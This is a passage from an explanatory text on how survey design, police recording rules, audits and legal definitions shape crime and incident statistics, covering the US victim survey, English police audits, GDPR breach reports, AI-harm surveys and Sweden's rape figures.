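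| Rate in 2024 | Old questionnaire | New questionnaire | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All violent crime** (per 1,000 people) | **23.3** | **28.7** | **+23%** |
| Rape and sexual assault | 2.0 | 3.2 | +60% |
| Robbery | 2.2 | 2.2 | None |
| Aggravated assault | 4.7 | 4.5 | −4% |
| Simple assault | 14.4 | 18.8 | +31% |
| **All property crime** (per 1,000 households) | **97.6** | **138.0** | **+41%** |
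| Burglary and trespassing | 12.0 | 14.0 | +17% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 6.3 | 8.9 | +41% |
| Other theft | 79.3 | 104.6 | +32% |
| Vandalism | Not included | 10.4 | |

Part of the jump in property crime comes from a wider definition that now includes vandalism. Without vandalism, the rate is 127.6, which is 31% above the old figure. The crime analyst Jeff Asher compares the two versions of the survey in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (2026) and notes that the gap is generally larger for crimes that victims often do not report. Car theft is an exception, since victims report most car thefts but the survey still counted many more with the new questions.

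On the new questionnaire, the violent crime rate fell by 10%, from 28.7 in 2024 to 25.7 in 2025, although a fall of that size could be due to chance. Without the parallel run, the 2025 rate could only have been compared with the old questionnaire's 23.3 for 2024, and violence would have seemed to rise by 10%. For property crime, the same mistake would have turned a fall of 19% into a rise of 14%.

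People still made long comparisons across the break. According to CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* (2026), the Justice Department called the drop the largest since 1973. The 25% figure leaves out simple assault, which makes up most of the violence in the survey, and the claim compares a fall measured with the 2024 questionnaire to falls measured with two earlier ones. The FBI's violent crime rate, which likewise leaves out simple assault, also fell, but by only about 10%, from 362.9 to 327.6 per 100,000 people, according to Kiowa County Press' *Violent crime in US fell at record pace in 2025*.

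In England, adding questions about more kinds of crime had an even larger effect. The survey's first full estimates for fraud and computer misuse, published in 2016, came to 5.8 million offences in a year, compared with 6.3 million for all the other crimes it covered. Fraud already existed, but interviewers had not asked about it before.

### The share that reaches the police

The latest figures for the share of crimes reported to the police are for 2024, because the bureau will not publish its full report on 2025 until 2027.

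| Type of crime | Reported in 2023 | Reported in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **All violent crime** | **44.7%** | **47.9%** |
| Rape and sexual assault | 46.0% | 23.6% |
| Robbery | 42.4% | 73.4% |
| Aggravated assault | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| Simple assault | 40.9% | 40.4% |
| **All property crime** | **29.9%** | **30.5%** |
| Motor vehicle theft | 72.4% | 75.0% |
| Burglary and trespassing | 42.7% | 40.7% |
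| Other theft | 24.8% | 25.4% |

Victims report about three in four car thefts, partly because insurers want a police report, but only one in four ordinary thefts. A police total therefore gives far too much weight to stolen cars. The figures for rape and robbery are less trustworthy, because they changed more in a year than victims' habits are likely to have, and the 2024 shares come from half the usual sample.

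Even a modest change in the share of crimes reported can make crime appear to rise sharply. Suppose a city has 1,000 assaults a year and victims report 40% of them, so the police record 400. The next year the number of assaults is the same, but victims report 50%, perhaps because the police have introduced an online form. The police count rises by a quarter, to 500. If assaults had instead fallen by a fifth, to 800, the police would still have recorded 400, the same as the year before.

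If the number of incidents stays the same, a ten-point rise in the share reported changes the count most where people report the least, because the count is multiplied by the ratio of the new share to the old. A rise from 40% to 50% adds 25% to the count (50 ÷ 40 = 1.25), a rise from 80% to 90% adds only 12.5%, and a rise from 10% to 20% doubles it.

### When the survey and the FBI disagreed

In October 2023 the FBI announced that violent crime had fallen by 2% in 2022. The victim survey, published a month earlier, showed serious violent crime (rape, robbery and aggravated assault) rising by 75%, from 5.6 to 9.8 per 1,000 people. Rosenfeld and Lauritsen (2023), in *Did Violent Crime Go Up or Down?*, concluded that nobody could say with confidence whether violence other than homicide had risen or fallen.

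One of their explanations was that victims had become less willing to call the police, perhaps because short-staffed forces took longer to respond. The share of serious violent crimes reported fell from 52% to 48%, a relative fall of about 8%. For the police count to fall by only 2%, crime must have risen by about 7% (0.98 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 1.07). That is a rise where the FBI figure shows a fall, but it is far less than 75%. The survey's own count of crimes reported to the police also rose by 62%, as shown by the following rates from *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026).

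| Serious violent crimes per 1,000 people | Survey, all | Survey, reported to police | Police records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 2020 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 2021 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 2022 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| 2023 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

Timing explains more, because the survey counts crimes in the year of the interview. A robbery in August 2021 that the victim describes to an interviewer in January 2022 counts towards 2022. When Lauritsen and Lopez sorted the crimes by the year they happened, the rate for 2021 rose by about 30%, from 4.7 to 6.1. (Their rates are lower than the published ones because they divide by the whole population, including young children.) Violence had increased in the second half of 2021, but much of that increase appeared only in the survey's 2022 figures.

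The pandemic may also have lowered the survey's earlier figures. In 2020 interviewers stopped visiting homes for several months and could not bring in new households. *Crime Statistics 2022* (Lohr, 2023) reports that people tend to disclose more crime face to face and when they first join the survey. The statistical corrections may not have made up for losing those interviews. If so, part of the rise in 2022 came from a return to normal measurement.

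The size of a measured increase also depends on chance and on the unit counted. Asher counted victims instead of victimisations in *The UCR vs NCVS Conundrum* and got an increase of 36%. Combining the margins of error for the two years gave a range of 11% to 67%.

The FBI's figures had a weak base year as well, because so many police forces were missing from the 2021 data. In 2024 the FBI revised its estimates, and the 2.1% fall in 2022 became a 4.5% rise. The murder estimate changed more for 2021, which lost 1,074 deaths, than for 2022, which gained 625. RealClearInvestigations (2024) argued that even the revised figures showed a far smaller increase than the survey, and Donald Trump's presidential campaign accused the FBI of secretly changing its data. *Crime Stats Still Show a Decline Since 2020* (2024), by FactCheck.org, quotes two crime analysts who saw no evidence of dishonesty. One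 of them, Asher, advised ignoring the 2021 figures.

Leaving out 2020 and 2021 narrows the disagreement but doesn't end it. Between 2019 and 2022, reported violence rose by 38% in the survey and by 8% in police records. In 2024 the survey's rate for reported crime was 5.3, with a margin of error from 4.1 to 6.5. The police rate was 3.7, which is below that range. Asher is right that both sources show much less violence than in the early 1990s, but their figures for the past few years don't match.

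Falling participation makes it hard to treat the survey's results as correct. Lohr reports that about 49% of the people selected took part in 2024, compared with nearly 90% in 1993. Participation in 2024 was only about 40% among those aged 18 to 24, the age group that usually suffers the most crime.

### What a victim survey cannot find

The survey leaves out homicide because the victims cannot be interviewed. Death certificates provide a second source, and they agree well with police data. Between 2023 and 2024 the homicide rate fell by 15% in police data and by 13.5% in death certificates. The survey also leaves out children under 12, homeless people, prisoners and residents of nursing homes, as well as crimes against businesses.

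Rare crimes are hard to measure with surveys because even a large survey finds few victims. If a crime happens to one person in 100,000 each year, a survey that asked 240,000 people about the past year would find two or three victims on average. The typical error, relative to the count, is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of victims, or about 65% here. Reducing it to 10% would require about 100 victims, which would take about ten million interviews.

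Mistaken answers distort the estimate even more. Suppose one person in 10,000 was a victim, and one in 1,000 of the others says yes because they misunderstood the question or misremembered the date. The survey then finds about 11 victims per 10,000 people instead of one, and a larger sample doesn't correct this error.

A survey's wording can matter as much as its sample size. In 2010 the crime survey counted 188,380 victims of rape and sexual assault, while a federal health survey counted nearly 1.3 million incidents, according to Truthdig's *Rape Is Grossly Underreported in the U.S.* The units differ, but the health survey also described specific acts, while the crime survey relied more on respondents to recognise that what had happened to them was a crime.

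### Asking people about harm from AI

Surveys of AI harm are newer and much smaller than national crime surveys. The best-developed questions are about intimate deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry, Beard and Berryessa, 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2% said they had been victims. For *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), the American child-protection charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. About one in 17 said they had been a target, and one in eight said they knew somebody who had.

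Only the first of Thorn's two questions can measure how many victims there are. If one girl at a school of 500 is a victim and everybody hears about it, 499 pupils can truthfully say they know one. The answer to the first question rests on only about 70 respondents, though, and it misses anyone who has never seen the pictures classmates made of them.

The same problem affects a widely quoted figure on voice cloning. In 2023 McAfee, a security company that sells protection against scams, surveyed about 7,000 adults in seven countries and reported that a quarter had experienced a voice-clone scam or knew someone who had. Only 10% said that it had happened to them. Even that figure is uncertain, because a victim can rarely tell whether the voice on the phone came from a computer or a good mimic. Respondents can reliably report that a caller pretended to be a relative and that they lost money,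 but they often have to guess whether AI was involved.

With chatbots, people know they were talking to a machine, but the harm is harder to define. Common Sense Media (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers about AI companions, meaning chatbots that people use as friends or partners. About a third of those who had used one reported feeling uncomfortable with something it had said or done. Discomfort can be trivial, so this figure covers far more than any count of AI incidents. It may still miss serious cases, including teenagers who have become dependent on a chatbot and are happy with it. A provider's usage data can include conversations that nobody would mention to an interviewer.

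| Harm | Can the victim report the harm? | Can the victim tell that AI was involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate deepfake | Only if they learn of the image | Usually, because they know they never posed for it |
| Voice-clone scam | Yes, once they discover the fraud | Often not |
| Distressing chatbot conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Dependency on a chatbot | Often not | Yes |
| Suicide after chatbot use | No, though a relative might | Only if someone finds the conversations |
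| Wrongful refusal of a loan or benefit | They know of the refusal but not that it was wrong | Often not |

No victim survey can count the cases in the last row. Suppose that in a town of 100,000 adults, lenders refuse 4,000 loan applicants in a year. A model made 3,000 of those decisions, and 300 of the people it refused should have qualified. If an interviewer asks people whether an AI system has treated them unfairly, most of the 300 will say no, because they think a bank clerk turned them down for good reason. Some of the other 3,700 will blame a computer and say yes. If the interviewer asks only whether a lender has refused them a loan, the count is 4,000. Neither question can isolate the 300 wrongful refusals, however many people the survey includes.

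A benefits claimant may likewise receive a letter saying that she does not qualify, with no mention of the software that scored her claim. If the score was wrong, the evidence is in the agency's files, where an auditor could check her claim against the rules and compare it with similar claims that the software approved.

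## One definition, many recorders: English police forces and European data-breach reports

The 43 territorial police forces in England and Wales share one set of written rules for counting crimes. Inspectors' audits of police files show how differently the forces have applied those rules. The EU's data protection law provides a second test of a shared definition, but under that law the organisation that suffered the breach decides whether to report it.

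### The recording standard of 2002

The Home Office Counting Rules, issued by the interior ministry, took their current form in 1998. The police use them to decide whether an event is a crime, when to record it, how many crimes to count and under which heading. A ministerial answer in Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament, estimates that the 1998 revision raised total recorded crime by 14%.

The rules still left room for different habits. Some forces wrote down what a victim told them, while others investigated first and recorded a crime only if they found evidence. The National Crime Recording Standard, which took effect in April 2002, was meant to end this difference. It tells the police to record a crime against a victim if two conditions hold:

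- on the balance of probability, the events as reported amount to a crime in law;
- there is no credible evidence to the contrary.

If a woman reports that someone has stolen a bicycle from her garden, the police must record a theft even if they find no broken lock or witness. They can cancel the record later only if they obtain verifiable information, such as a neighbour's confirmation that he had borrowed the bicycle.

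Recorded crime rose by 7% in the standard's first year, to 5.9 million offences, according to the trade publication IFSEC Global. The Home Office estimated that the standard alone had added 10%. Without it, the total would have fallen by about 3% (1.07 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.97), which matches the adjusted figure in *Crime in England and Wales* (Simmons and Dodd, 2003). The victim survey showed a fall of 2%.

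Over a longer period the adjustment worked less well. The revisions of 1998 and 2002 together would have raised the count by about a quarter (1.14 × 1.10 ≈ 1.25) even if crime had not changed. A minister reported in Hansard's *Recorded crime* that, with both effects removed, the total was broadly unchanged between 1997–98 and 2002–03. But Simmons and Dodd found that crime measured by the victim survey fell by 25% over roughly the same years. Either victims had become more willing to call the police, or the two revisions had raised the count by more than the Home Office estimated.

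The minister responsible conceded in Hansard (2003) that the standard made it harder to compare years, but argued that it gave a fairer basis for comparing forces. Hallam (2003), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, was less hopeful, expecting a lot of bureaucracy and perhaps only a modest gain in reliability.

The victim survey offers a way to judge who was right. Statisticians use it to estimate how many crimes the public reported, then compare that estimate with the number the police recorded for the same types of crime, as the Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018) explains. The police inspectorate, then called Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC), set out the results in *Crime-recording* (2014).

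| Period | Police records as a share of crimes that victims said they had reported |
|---|---|
| 1981 to 1999 | 50–60% |
| 2004 | Over 90% |
| 2012–13 | About 70% |
| 2013–14 | About 81% |

The share rose steeply after 2002, when the new standard came with regular audits. The Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, checked the forces' records four times between 2003 and 2007. The share fell after the audits stopped, although the rules stayed largely the same. A fall from 90% to 70% would cut recorded crime by 22% even if the public reported just as many crimes. Hallam was too pessimistic about the years with audits, but the standard was much less effective without them.

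### What the inspectors found in 2014

HMIC inspected all 43 forces in 2014. Its auditors listened to calls from the public, read the police logs and decided for themselves which reports the rules required the police to record as crimes. The national sample contained 6,880 such reports. The auditors then looked for the matching crime records.

| Type of crime | Share of reported crimes left unrecorded |
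|---|---|
| **All crime except fraud** | **19%** |
| Violence against the person | 33% |
| Sexual offences | 26% |
| Criminal damage | 14% |
| Burglary | 11% |

The overall figure, which has a margin of error of two percentage points, implies that the police did not record more than 800,000 reported crimes a year. These are in addition to the crimes that victims never report. If victims report 40% of violent crimes and the police record 67% of those, only about 27% of violent crimes appear in the official count.

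The share of crimes recorded also varied with how the report arrived. Specialist crime-recording centres recorded 98% of the crimes that callers reported to them directly. Ordinary call centres, which usually logged an incident and waited until an officer had attended before deciding whether to record a crime, recorded 81%. On the separate computer systems that child-protection and other specialist units used, the auditors found records for only 55%.

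Some staff had made up requirements. An inspector at a police station's front counter heard a woman report the theft of her handbag, £40 and a mobile phone. The clerk told her he could not record a crime without the phone's serial number. No such rule exists, and the clerk ignored the bag and the money. Nobody would have logged the conversation, so an audit of the files could not have found it.

Forces differed widely in the share of reported crimes they recorded. Among crimes reported through call centres, the West Midlands force had recorded 328 of the 332 in its sample, and West Yorkshire had recorded 150 of 221. If the public had reported the same number of crimes to each, the West Midlands would have appeared to have about 45% more crime than West Yorkshire, only because its police followed the recording rules more closely. HMIC warns that the samples are too small for precise comparisons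 between forces, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 99% and 68%.

In the same year, the statistics regulator stripped the police figures of the National Statistics label, which marks official figures that meet its code of practice. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) lists the evidence behind that decision, including the unrecorded crimes, the growing gap between police figures and the survey, and criticism from parliamentary committees.

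### Better recording and bigger figures

The inspectorate, which now also covers fire services, has continued to audit the police. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?*, published in August 2025, shows how much recording has improved.

| Share of reported crimes recorded | 2014 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| All crime except fraud | 80.5% | 94.8% |
| Violent crime | 66.9% | 93.6% |
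| Sexual offences | 74.2% | 95.9% |

The UK Government warned in 2014 that better recording might raise the figures without any rise in crime. Recorded crime, excluding fraud and computer misuse, then grew from 3.6 million offences in the year to March 2015 to 5.2 million in the year to March 2026, a rise of 44%. In *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which publishes the figures, attributes the growth largely to better recording.

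The improvement in recording that the audits found can account for less than half of the increase. A rise in the recording share from 80.5% to 94.8% would increase the count by only 18% (94.8 ÷ 80.5 ≈ 1.18). Other changes must explain the rest, such as new offences, new counting rules, better recording on systems outside the main audit, and victims becoming more willing to come forward. More crime is unlikely to explain the increase in offences that the victim survey covers, since the survey shows most of them falling over the decade. It might explain part of the increase in offences that the survey leaves out, such as shoplifting.

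Audits also gave the police a reason to record too much. Inspectors mark a force down for missing crimes but not for recording crimes that never happened. One force told the regulator that it had started "recording everything" after a poor grade, and it later had to cancel records of crimes it had disproved. HMICFRS estimates that 2.3% of recorded crimes should not be in the figures, and that about 285,000 reported crimes, or roughly 5%, are missing from them. The error is now much smaller than in 2014, and the wrongly recorded crimes partly offset the missing ones in the total.

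Forces still differ, recording between 86.4% and 98.1% of reported crimes in the audits of 2021 to 2025. A force's share can also fall. The regulator notes that Sussex Police recorded 94.6% of reported crimes in a 2016 inspection but only 85.6% in the 2021–22 round. The forces use seven computer systems, and changing from one to another can interrupt the figures. After such a change, Devon and Cornwall Police could not send the Home Office any crime data for October 2022 to December 2023.

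### How many crimes in one report

England's version of the hierarchy rule is called the principal crime rule. Until 2018 the police recorded only the most serious crime in an incident. From 2018, a change made in 2017 required them to record stalking, harassment or controlling behaviour as well as the most serious other crime. In 2023 the Home Office went back to one crime per incident, except for modern slavery and passport application fraud.

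Suppose a man stalks his former partner for months and then punches her, and she reports all of it in one call. Under the 2017 change, the police would record two crimes, the stalking and the assault. Under the 2023 rule they record only one, which HMICFRS says will nearly always be the stalking unless the other crime is very serious, such as rape. They would leave the assault out of the count but should still investigate it.

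The Domestic Abuse Commissioner, an official who speaks for victims, reports in *Nearly eighteen thousand domestic abuse crimes missing from statistics* (2024) that police recorded 17,600 (8%) fewer domestic abuse crimes in the last quarter of 2023 than in the second quarter, before the change had fully taken effect. Comparing different seasons could mislead, but the report also gives a fall of 7% from the last quarter of 2022. The figures do not isolate the effect of the one-crime rule, because the Home Office had also allowed the police to stop counting some threatening or abusive messages.

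The effect still looks far larger than that of the American hierarchy rule, which removed less than 0.5 per cent of aggravated assaults in Rantala's data. Stalking and coercive control consist of repeated acts, many of them crimes in themselves, so a rule that keeps one crime per report removes many crimes from the count. The commissioner feared that the new figures would understate domestic abuse. Police chiefs expected the simpler rules to save 443,000 hours of officers' time. People in policing also told the regulator that the 2017 rule had led officers to record too many stalking and harassment offences.

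The change also made it harder to compare audits from before and after it. Gloucestershire's recording share rose from 86.0% in 2021 to 97.6% in 2023, but the regulator warns that the figures are not directly comparable because inspectors checked the force against different rules.

The police figures have still not regained their official accreditation, according to ONS's *Crime in England and Wales QMI* (2026). The victim survey regained its accreditation in October 2024, and homicide figures from a separate Home Office index have been accredited since 2016. ONS prefers police figures to the survey for homicide, robbery and offences with weapons, but changes in recording can affect even these. Recorded robbery rose by 10% in the year to March 2026, mainly because the police had improved how they record robberies of businesses, while robberies of personal property fell by 9%.

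### When the recorder has a target

The English police had a motive to leave crimes out, because for years the government and their own chiefs judged them by whether recorded crime fell. Channel 4 News (2014) reported that in HMIC's online survey, a fifth of a sample of 8,600 police officers and staff said they had felt pressure in the previous six months not to record certain crimes. People chose whether to answer, so the true share could be lower. HMIC looked for proof of dishonesty and found relatively little, though several forces admitted that targets had distorted their records in the past. It blamed most of the missing crimes on weak supervision and ignorance of the rules.

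Since 1994, New York police commanders have had to answer for their precincts' crime figures at regular meetings known as CompStat. In 2008, the criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman, who wrote *The Crime Numbers Game* (2012), surveyed retired senior officers, and more than a hundred said they knew of improper changes to crime reports. One method was to look up a low price for a stolen item online, because a theft of $1,000 or less did not count as grand larceny, one of the seven major crimes on which the department judged its commanders.

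Such recollections cannot show how many records officers changed. The police commissioner appointed a committee of former prosecutors, which examined the department's own audits and concluded in 2013 that misclassified reports could appreciably affect some of the city's crime rates.

More is known about the size of the error in Los Angeles. In 2014 the *Los Angeles Times* reviewed a year of police records and found nearly 1,200 violent crimes that officers had classified as minor offences. The police department's inspector general then estimated that officers had wrongly recorded more than 25,000 aggravated assaults as minor between 2008 and 2014. Correcting these records would have raised the recorded number of aggravated assaults by about 36%.

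Officers told the newspaper that they were under pressure to meet targets, while the department blamed mistakes. Random mistakes would also have turned many minor assaults into serious ones, so they cannot easily explain an error this lopsided. A shared misunderstanding could explain it, for instance if officers thought that an attack with a weapon was serious only when it caused an injury. The Los Angeles evidence, like the English evidence, is much stronger on how many crimes were misclassified than on why.

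### Do official figures measure only the police?

The American sociologists John Kitsuse and Aaron Cicourel took a more radical view in "A Note on the Uses of Official Statistics" (1963). They distinguished between conduct that breaks a rule and the official actions that turn some of this conduct into a statistic. On their account, police officers, courts and clerks produce a juvenile delinquency rate by deciding whom to stop, what to call an act and whether to record it. The rate is good evidence of how these organisations work but poor evidence of why young people break the law. Rates in two cities may differ only because their police work differently.

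Much of the English record supports this argument. Recorded crime grew by 44% over eleven years while the survey showed most crime falling, and the share of reported crimes that police recorded fell when audits stopped. The argument is almost entirely right for some offences. Drug possession, for example, has no victim to report it, so the count depends on how many people the police search.

For crimes with victims, England has two ways to separate the conduct of the police from the amount of crime, which makes the argument much less damaging. In 2014 HMIC's audit of police files found that the police recorded 81% of reported crimes. Comparing police records with the victim survey, which is based on interviews with the public, also gave about 81%.

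The audit and the survey agree even though they go wrong in different ways. An audit misses complaints made at the front counter that nobody logged, while a survey depends on people's memories and their honesty about whether they called the police. Kitsuse and Cicourel could reply that auditors and interviewers also belong to organisations and apply their own categories, but if each method measured only its own procedures, there would be no reason for the results to agree. The agreement is not exact proof, since the survey covers fewer types of crime and HMIC cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable. It is still good evidence that a recording share can be measured, and a measured share can be used to correct a count.

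### The same law in every member state

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that accidentally or unlawfully leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to someone seeing or receiving the data without authorisation. The definition covers both a letter sent to the wrong address and the theft of a million passwords.

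The organisation in charge of the data must report a breach to its national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A firm that loses an encrypted laptop and has a copy of the data usually need not report the loss, but a hospital that sends a patient's HIV test result to a stranger must report it. Careful people would disagree about many cases in between, such as a bank statement that a neighbour opens by mistake and hands back.

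National authorities publish the number of reports they receive. The rates below use each country's population at the start of 2024.

| Country | Breaches reported in 2024 (rounded) | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 38,000 | 210 |
| Ireland | 7,800 | 145 |
| France | 5,600 | 8 |
| Spain | 2,900 | 6 |
| Italy | 2,200 | 4 |

Germany has separate authorities for its states, so a national total requires adding up their figures. The law firm DLA Piper counted about 27,800 German reports in the year to January 2025, or 33 per 100,000 people. The Dutch rate is therefore about six times the German one and more than fifty times the Italian one, although all three countries use the same definition, deadline and threshold.

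Real differences in security are unlikely to explain much of this fiftyfold gap. Eurostat asked businesses with ten or more employees whether they had suffered a computer security incident in 2021 that made systems unavailable, or that damaged or exposed data. About 22% across the EU said yes, and about 30% in the Netherlands. The highest national figure, for Finland, was only about four times the lowest, for Bulgaria. The comparison is imperfect because the survey leaves out public bodies and very small firms. It also counts hardware failures that expose nobody's data, so it measures something broader than a breach under the GDPR.

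Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin and report breaches affecting several countries to the Irish authority, but this can explain only a small part of Ireland's high rate. About half of the Irish reports in 2024 concerned letters, emails and other correspondence sent to the wrong person, a mistake that any hospital, bank or council makes. Leaving all of these out would reduce the Irish rate to about 73, still some nine times the full French rate. Trivial cases therefore cannot explain the whole gap either, although a stricter reading of the risk threshold in France would remove many of them.

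Habit is a more promising explanation. Dutch organisations have had a general duty to report data breaches since January 2016, more than two years before the GDPR applied, and Ireland had a code of practice on reporting from 2010. By 2018, organisations in both countries had staff and procedures for reporting and were used to reporting small mistakes. Fear of fines fits the figures less well, because Spain's authority has issued the most fines under the GDPR, yet Spain has one of the lowest rates in the table.

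The counting unit also distorts the figures. If criminals break into a payroll company that works for 500 employers, each employer is responsible for its own staff's data and may have to report, so one attack can produce 500 reports. A country's total can therefore jump because of one attack on a popular supplier. European guidance also allows an organisation to combine several similar breaches within a short time into a single report.

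None of these explanations has had a test as good as the English audit, so how much each contributes remains a matter of judgement. Such a test is possible because the GDPR requires organisations to keep an internal record of every breach, including those they decide not to report. Each country's authority could read these records at a random sample of organisations and calculate what share of reportable breaches had been reported to it. Auditors would still miss breaches that nobody noticed or wrote down, just as HMIC could not audit the conversation at the front counter.

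Changing the reporting threshold could make the figures even harder to compare over time. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that organisations should report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and do so within 96 hours. Under this rule the Dutch and Irish totals would probably fall much further than the Italian total, because they include so many minor cases. The countries would then look more alike even if their data security had not changed.

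### What to expect from reports about AI

Under the EU AI Act, companies will report serious incidents to authorities in the member state where the incident happened, much as they report data breaches under the GDPR. If AI reports follow the same pattern as breach reports, the first national totals will differ far more than the amount of harm does. The countries with the highest totals may well be those whose companies are most used to reporting, and ranking countries by these totals would make those that record the fewest incidents look safest. A steep rise in the early years may mean only that more companies have learned what the law requires.

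Companies also have more control over the record than the police do. An AI provider holds the logs and helps to decide whether its own product caused the harm. A burglary victim can complain if the police do nothing, but a person harmed by an AI system often does not know that AI was involved. Companies seldom disclose AI incidents unprompted, and a report can lead to a fine, a lawsuit or bad publicity. Doubtful cases are therefore likely to go unreported, especially those where the causal link is hard to prove.

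Penalties for failing to report incidents would encourage over-reporting. English police forces began recording doubtful crimes as a precaution after inspectors graded them on the crimes they had missed, and AI companies could similarly report large numbers of minor malfunctions. Auditors who check for both missed incidents and unnecessary reports, using the same method in every member state, could estimate what share of incidents each country records. If that share were 20% in one country and 60% in another, 100 reports from the first and 300 from the second would each imply about 500 incidents.

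## Comparing countries: Sweden's rape figures and the international classification of crime

Countries have different laws and counting rules for most crimes, whereas English police forces work under one criminal law and EU countries share the GDPR's definition of a data breach. Rape is the best-studied example of these differences. *European Sourcebook of Crime and Criminal Justice Statistics 2024* (Aebi, Caneppele and colleagues, 2024) reports that Swedish police recorded 96 rapes per 100,000 people in 2021, compared with 8.7 in Switzerland and 3.1 in Poland. The median of the 21 countries with figures for that year was 7.4, and only England and Wales, at 118, had a higher rate than Sweden.

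### Why Swedish police record so many rapes

In many European countries, an act is rape only if the attacker used violence. Swedish law also covers sex with someone in a particularly vulnerable situation, such as a person who is very drunk. About 40% of the rapes of women reported in Sweden in 2016 were of this kind and involved no violence, according to *Reported and cleared rapes in Europe* by Holmberg and Lewenhagen (2020) of the Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention (Brå), a government agency.

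Swedish lawmakers have widened the legal definition of rape more than once. In April 2005 they moved some acts from sexual exploitation to rape. Brå's *Sexual offences* notes that reports of sexual coercion and exploitation fell over the next few years while reports of rape rose. A statistician could have avoided most of this break in the figures by adding the categories together, because the reform mainly moved acts between them.

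In July 2018 Sweden began defining rape by the absence of consent (Holmberg 2025, *Application and consequences of the consent law*). The recorded rate rose by 30% between 2017 and 2021, but the new law may not be the main reason. Finland's rate rose by 48% over the same period, before its own consent law took effect in 2023.

Swedish police also count every act separately. If a woman reports that her husband raped her once a month for two years, they record 24 rapes, while police in many other countries record one. Aebi found that Sweden counts one rape for each offender, so an attack by three men adds three to the total. According to Brå, the figures usually combine attempted and completed crimes.

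Swedish police record a rape whenever somebody reports one, without first checking whether the facts meet the legal definition. The figures therefore include cases that later turn out to be a different sexual offence or no crime at all, according to Brå's *How common is rape in Sweden compared to other European countries* (2011). Many other countries exclude such cases. Swedish recording is also unusually inclusive for other crimes against the person, which helps explain why Sweden registered ten times as many assaults as Greece.

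Swedish victims may also be more willing to go to the police. Nobody can measure this directly, because no country knows how many rapes happen. Holmberg and Lewenhagen instead point out that Sweden ranks high on trust in the justice system, gender equality and rejection of myths about rape, all of which tend to accompany higher reporting.

### Sweden under German rules

German police add offences to their statistics after the investigation, and they generally count repeated offences against the same victim as one. Brå's *Difficult to compare rape statistics in European countries* (2020) recalculates Sweden's figures for 2016 as if Sweden had Germany's law and statistical rules, which reduces the number of reported rapes by three quarters. The same reduction would lower the 2016 rate given by Aebi and colleagues from 68 to about 17 per 100,000.

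The 40% figure gives a rough idea of how much the definition contributes to the reduction. If German law excluded every case without violence, 60% of the Swedish total would remain. To reach 25%, the German recording rules would have to remove about 58% of those remaining cases (1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.58). On this assumption, the recording rules reduce the count by a larger proportion than the definition does.

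Brå could do this because Swedish records are detailed. As with Rantala's American data, the conversion works in only one direction. A country that records two years of abuse as one entry cannot later work out how many rapes Sweden would have counted.

Brå concluded that Sweden would fall to around the middle of the European table. This ranking is less certain than the comparison with Germany, because it compares an adjusted Swedish figure with other countries' published figures, some of which would also be lower under German rules.

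The rules that raise the number of reported rapes also make the Swedish police look less effective. In 2017 the official clearance rate for reported rapes was 80% in Germany, 57% in Denmark, 11% in Sweden and 3% in England and Wales. Some countries count a case as cleared once the police have a suspect, while Sweden requires a prosecution or a similar formal outcome. Sweden also divides by a larger number of reports. After Brå adjusted for such differences, the rates in the five countries it studied were between 7% and 13%, with Sweden and Germany both at 7%.

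In 2012 the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights surveyed women in 27 countries about violence since the age of 15, which provides a check that does not depend on police records. In Sweden 11% said they had been raped. The share was highest in the Netherlands, at 14%, and lowest in Croatia, at 3%. Yet in 2016 Swedish police recorded more than seven times as many rapes per person as Dutch police. The survey covers many years of women's lives and the police figures cover only one, but this difference is unlikely to explain why the police figures show such a large gap in the opposite direction. The survey asked about intercourse forced by violence, so it provides little information about the cases that Sweden's broader definition adds.

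Even after the adjustment, Sweden still has more reported rapes than Spain, Portugal, Poland and Greece, and more Swedish women report rape in the survey. Holmberg and Lewenhagen accept that rape may really be more common in Sweden than in those countries. But Swedish women may also be more willing to tell both the police and an interviewer about a rape, so the agreement between the two sources does not prove that rape is more common there.

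### What the European Sourcebook records

To adjust other countries' figures, statisticians need to know each country's counting rules. The group behind the Sourcebook has collected these rules since the 1990s, initially under the Council of Europe, and published the Sourcebook's first edition in 1999. Aebi (2025), in *Working Group reports*, says the UN's crime survey later adopted the group's framework for describing counting rules and definitions. National experts answer standard questions, and the Sourcebook prints their answers beside the crime figures. The table below gives some of those answers for four places, with their rape rates.

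| | Sweden | Switzerland | England and Wales | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does an offence enter the statistics? | When reported | When reported | When reported | After investigation |
| What is the counting unit? | Offence | Offence | Offence | Offence |
| Do police count only the most serious offence? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| How do they count repeated offences? | Two or more | Two or more | One | One |
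| How do they count one offence by several people? | Two or more | Two or more | Not stated | One |
| **Recorded rapes per 100,000 people, 2021** | **96.0** | **8.7** | **117.7** | **3.1** |

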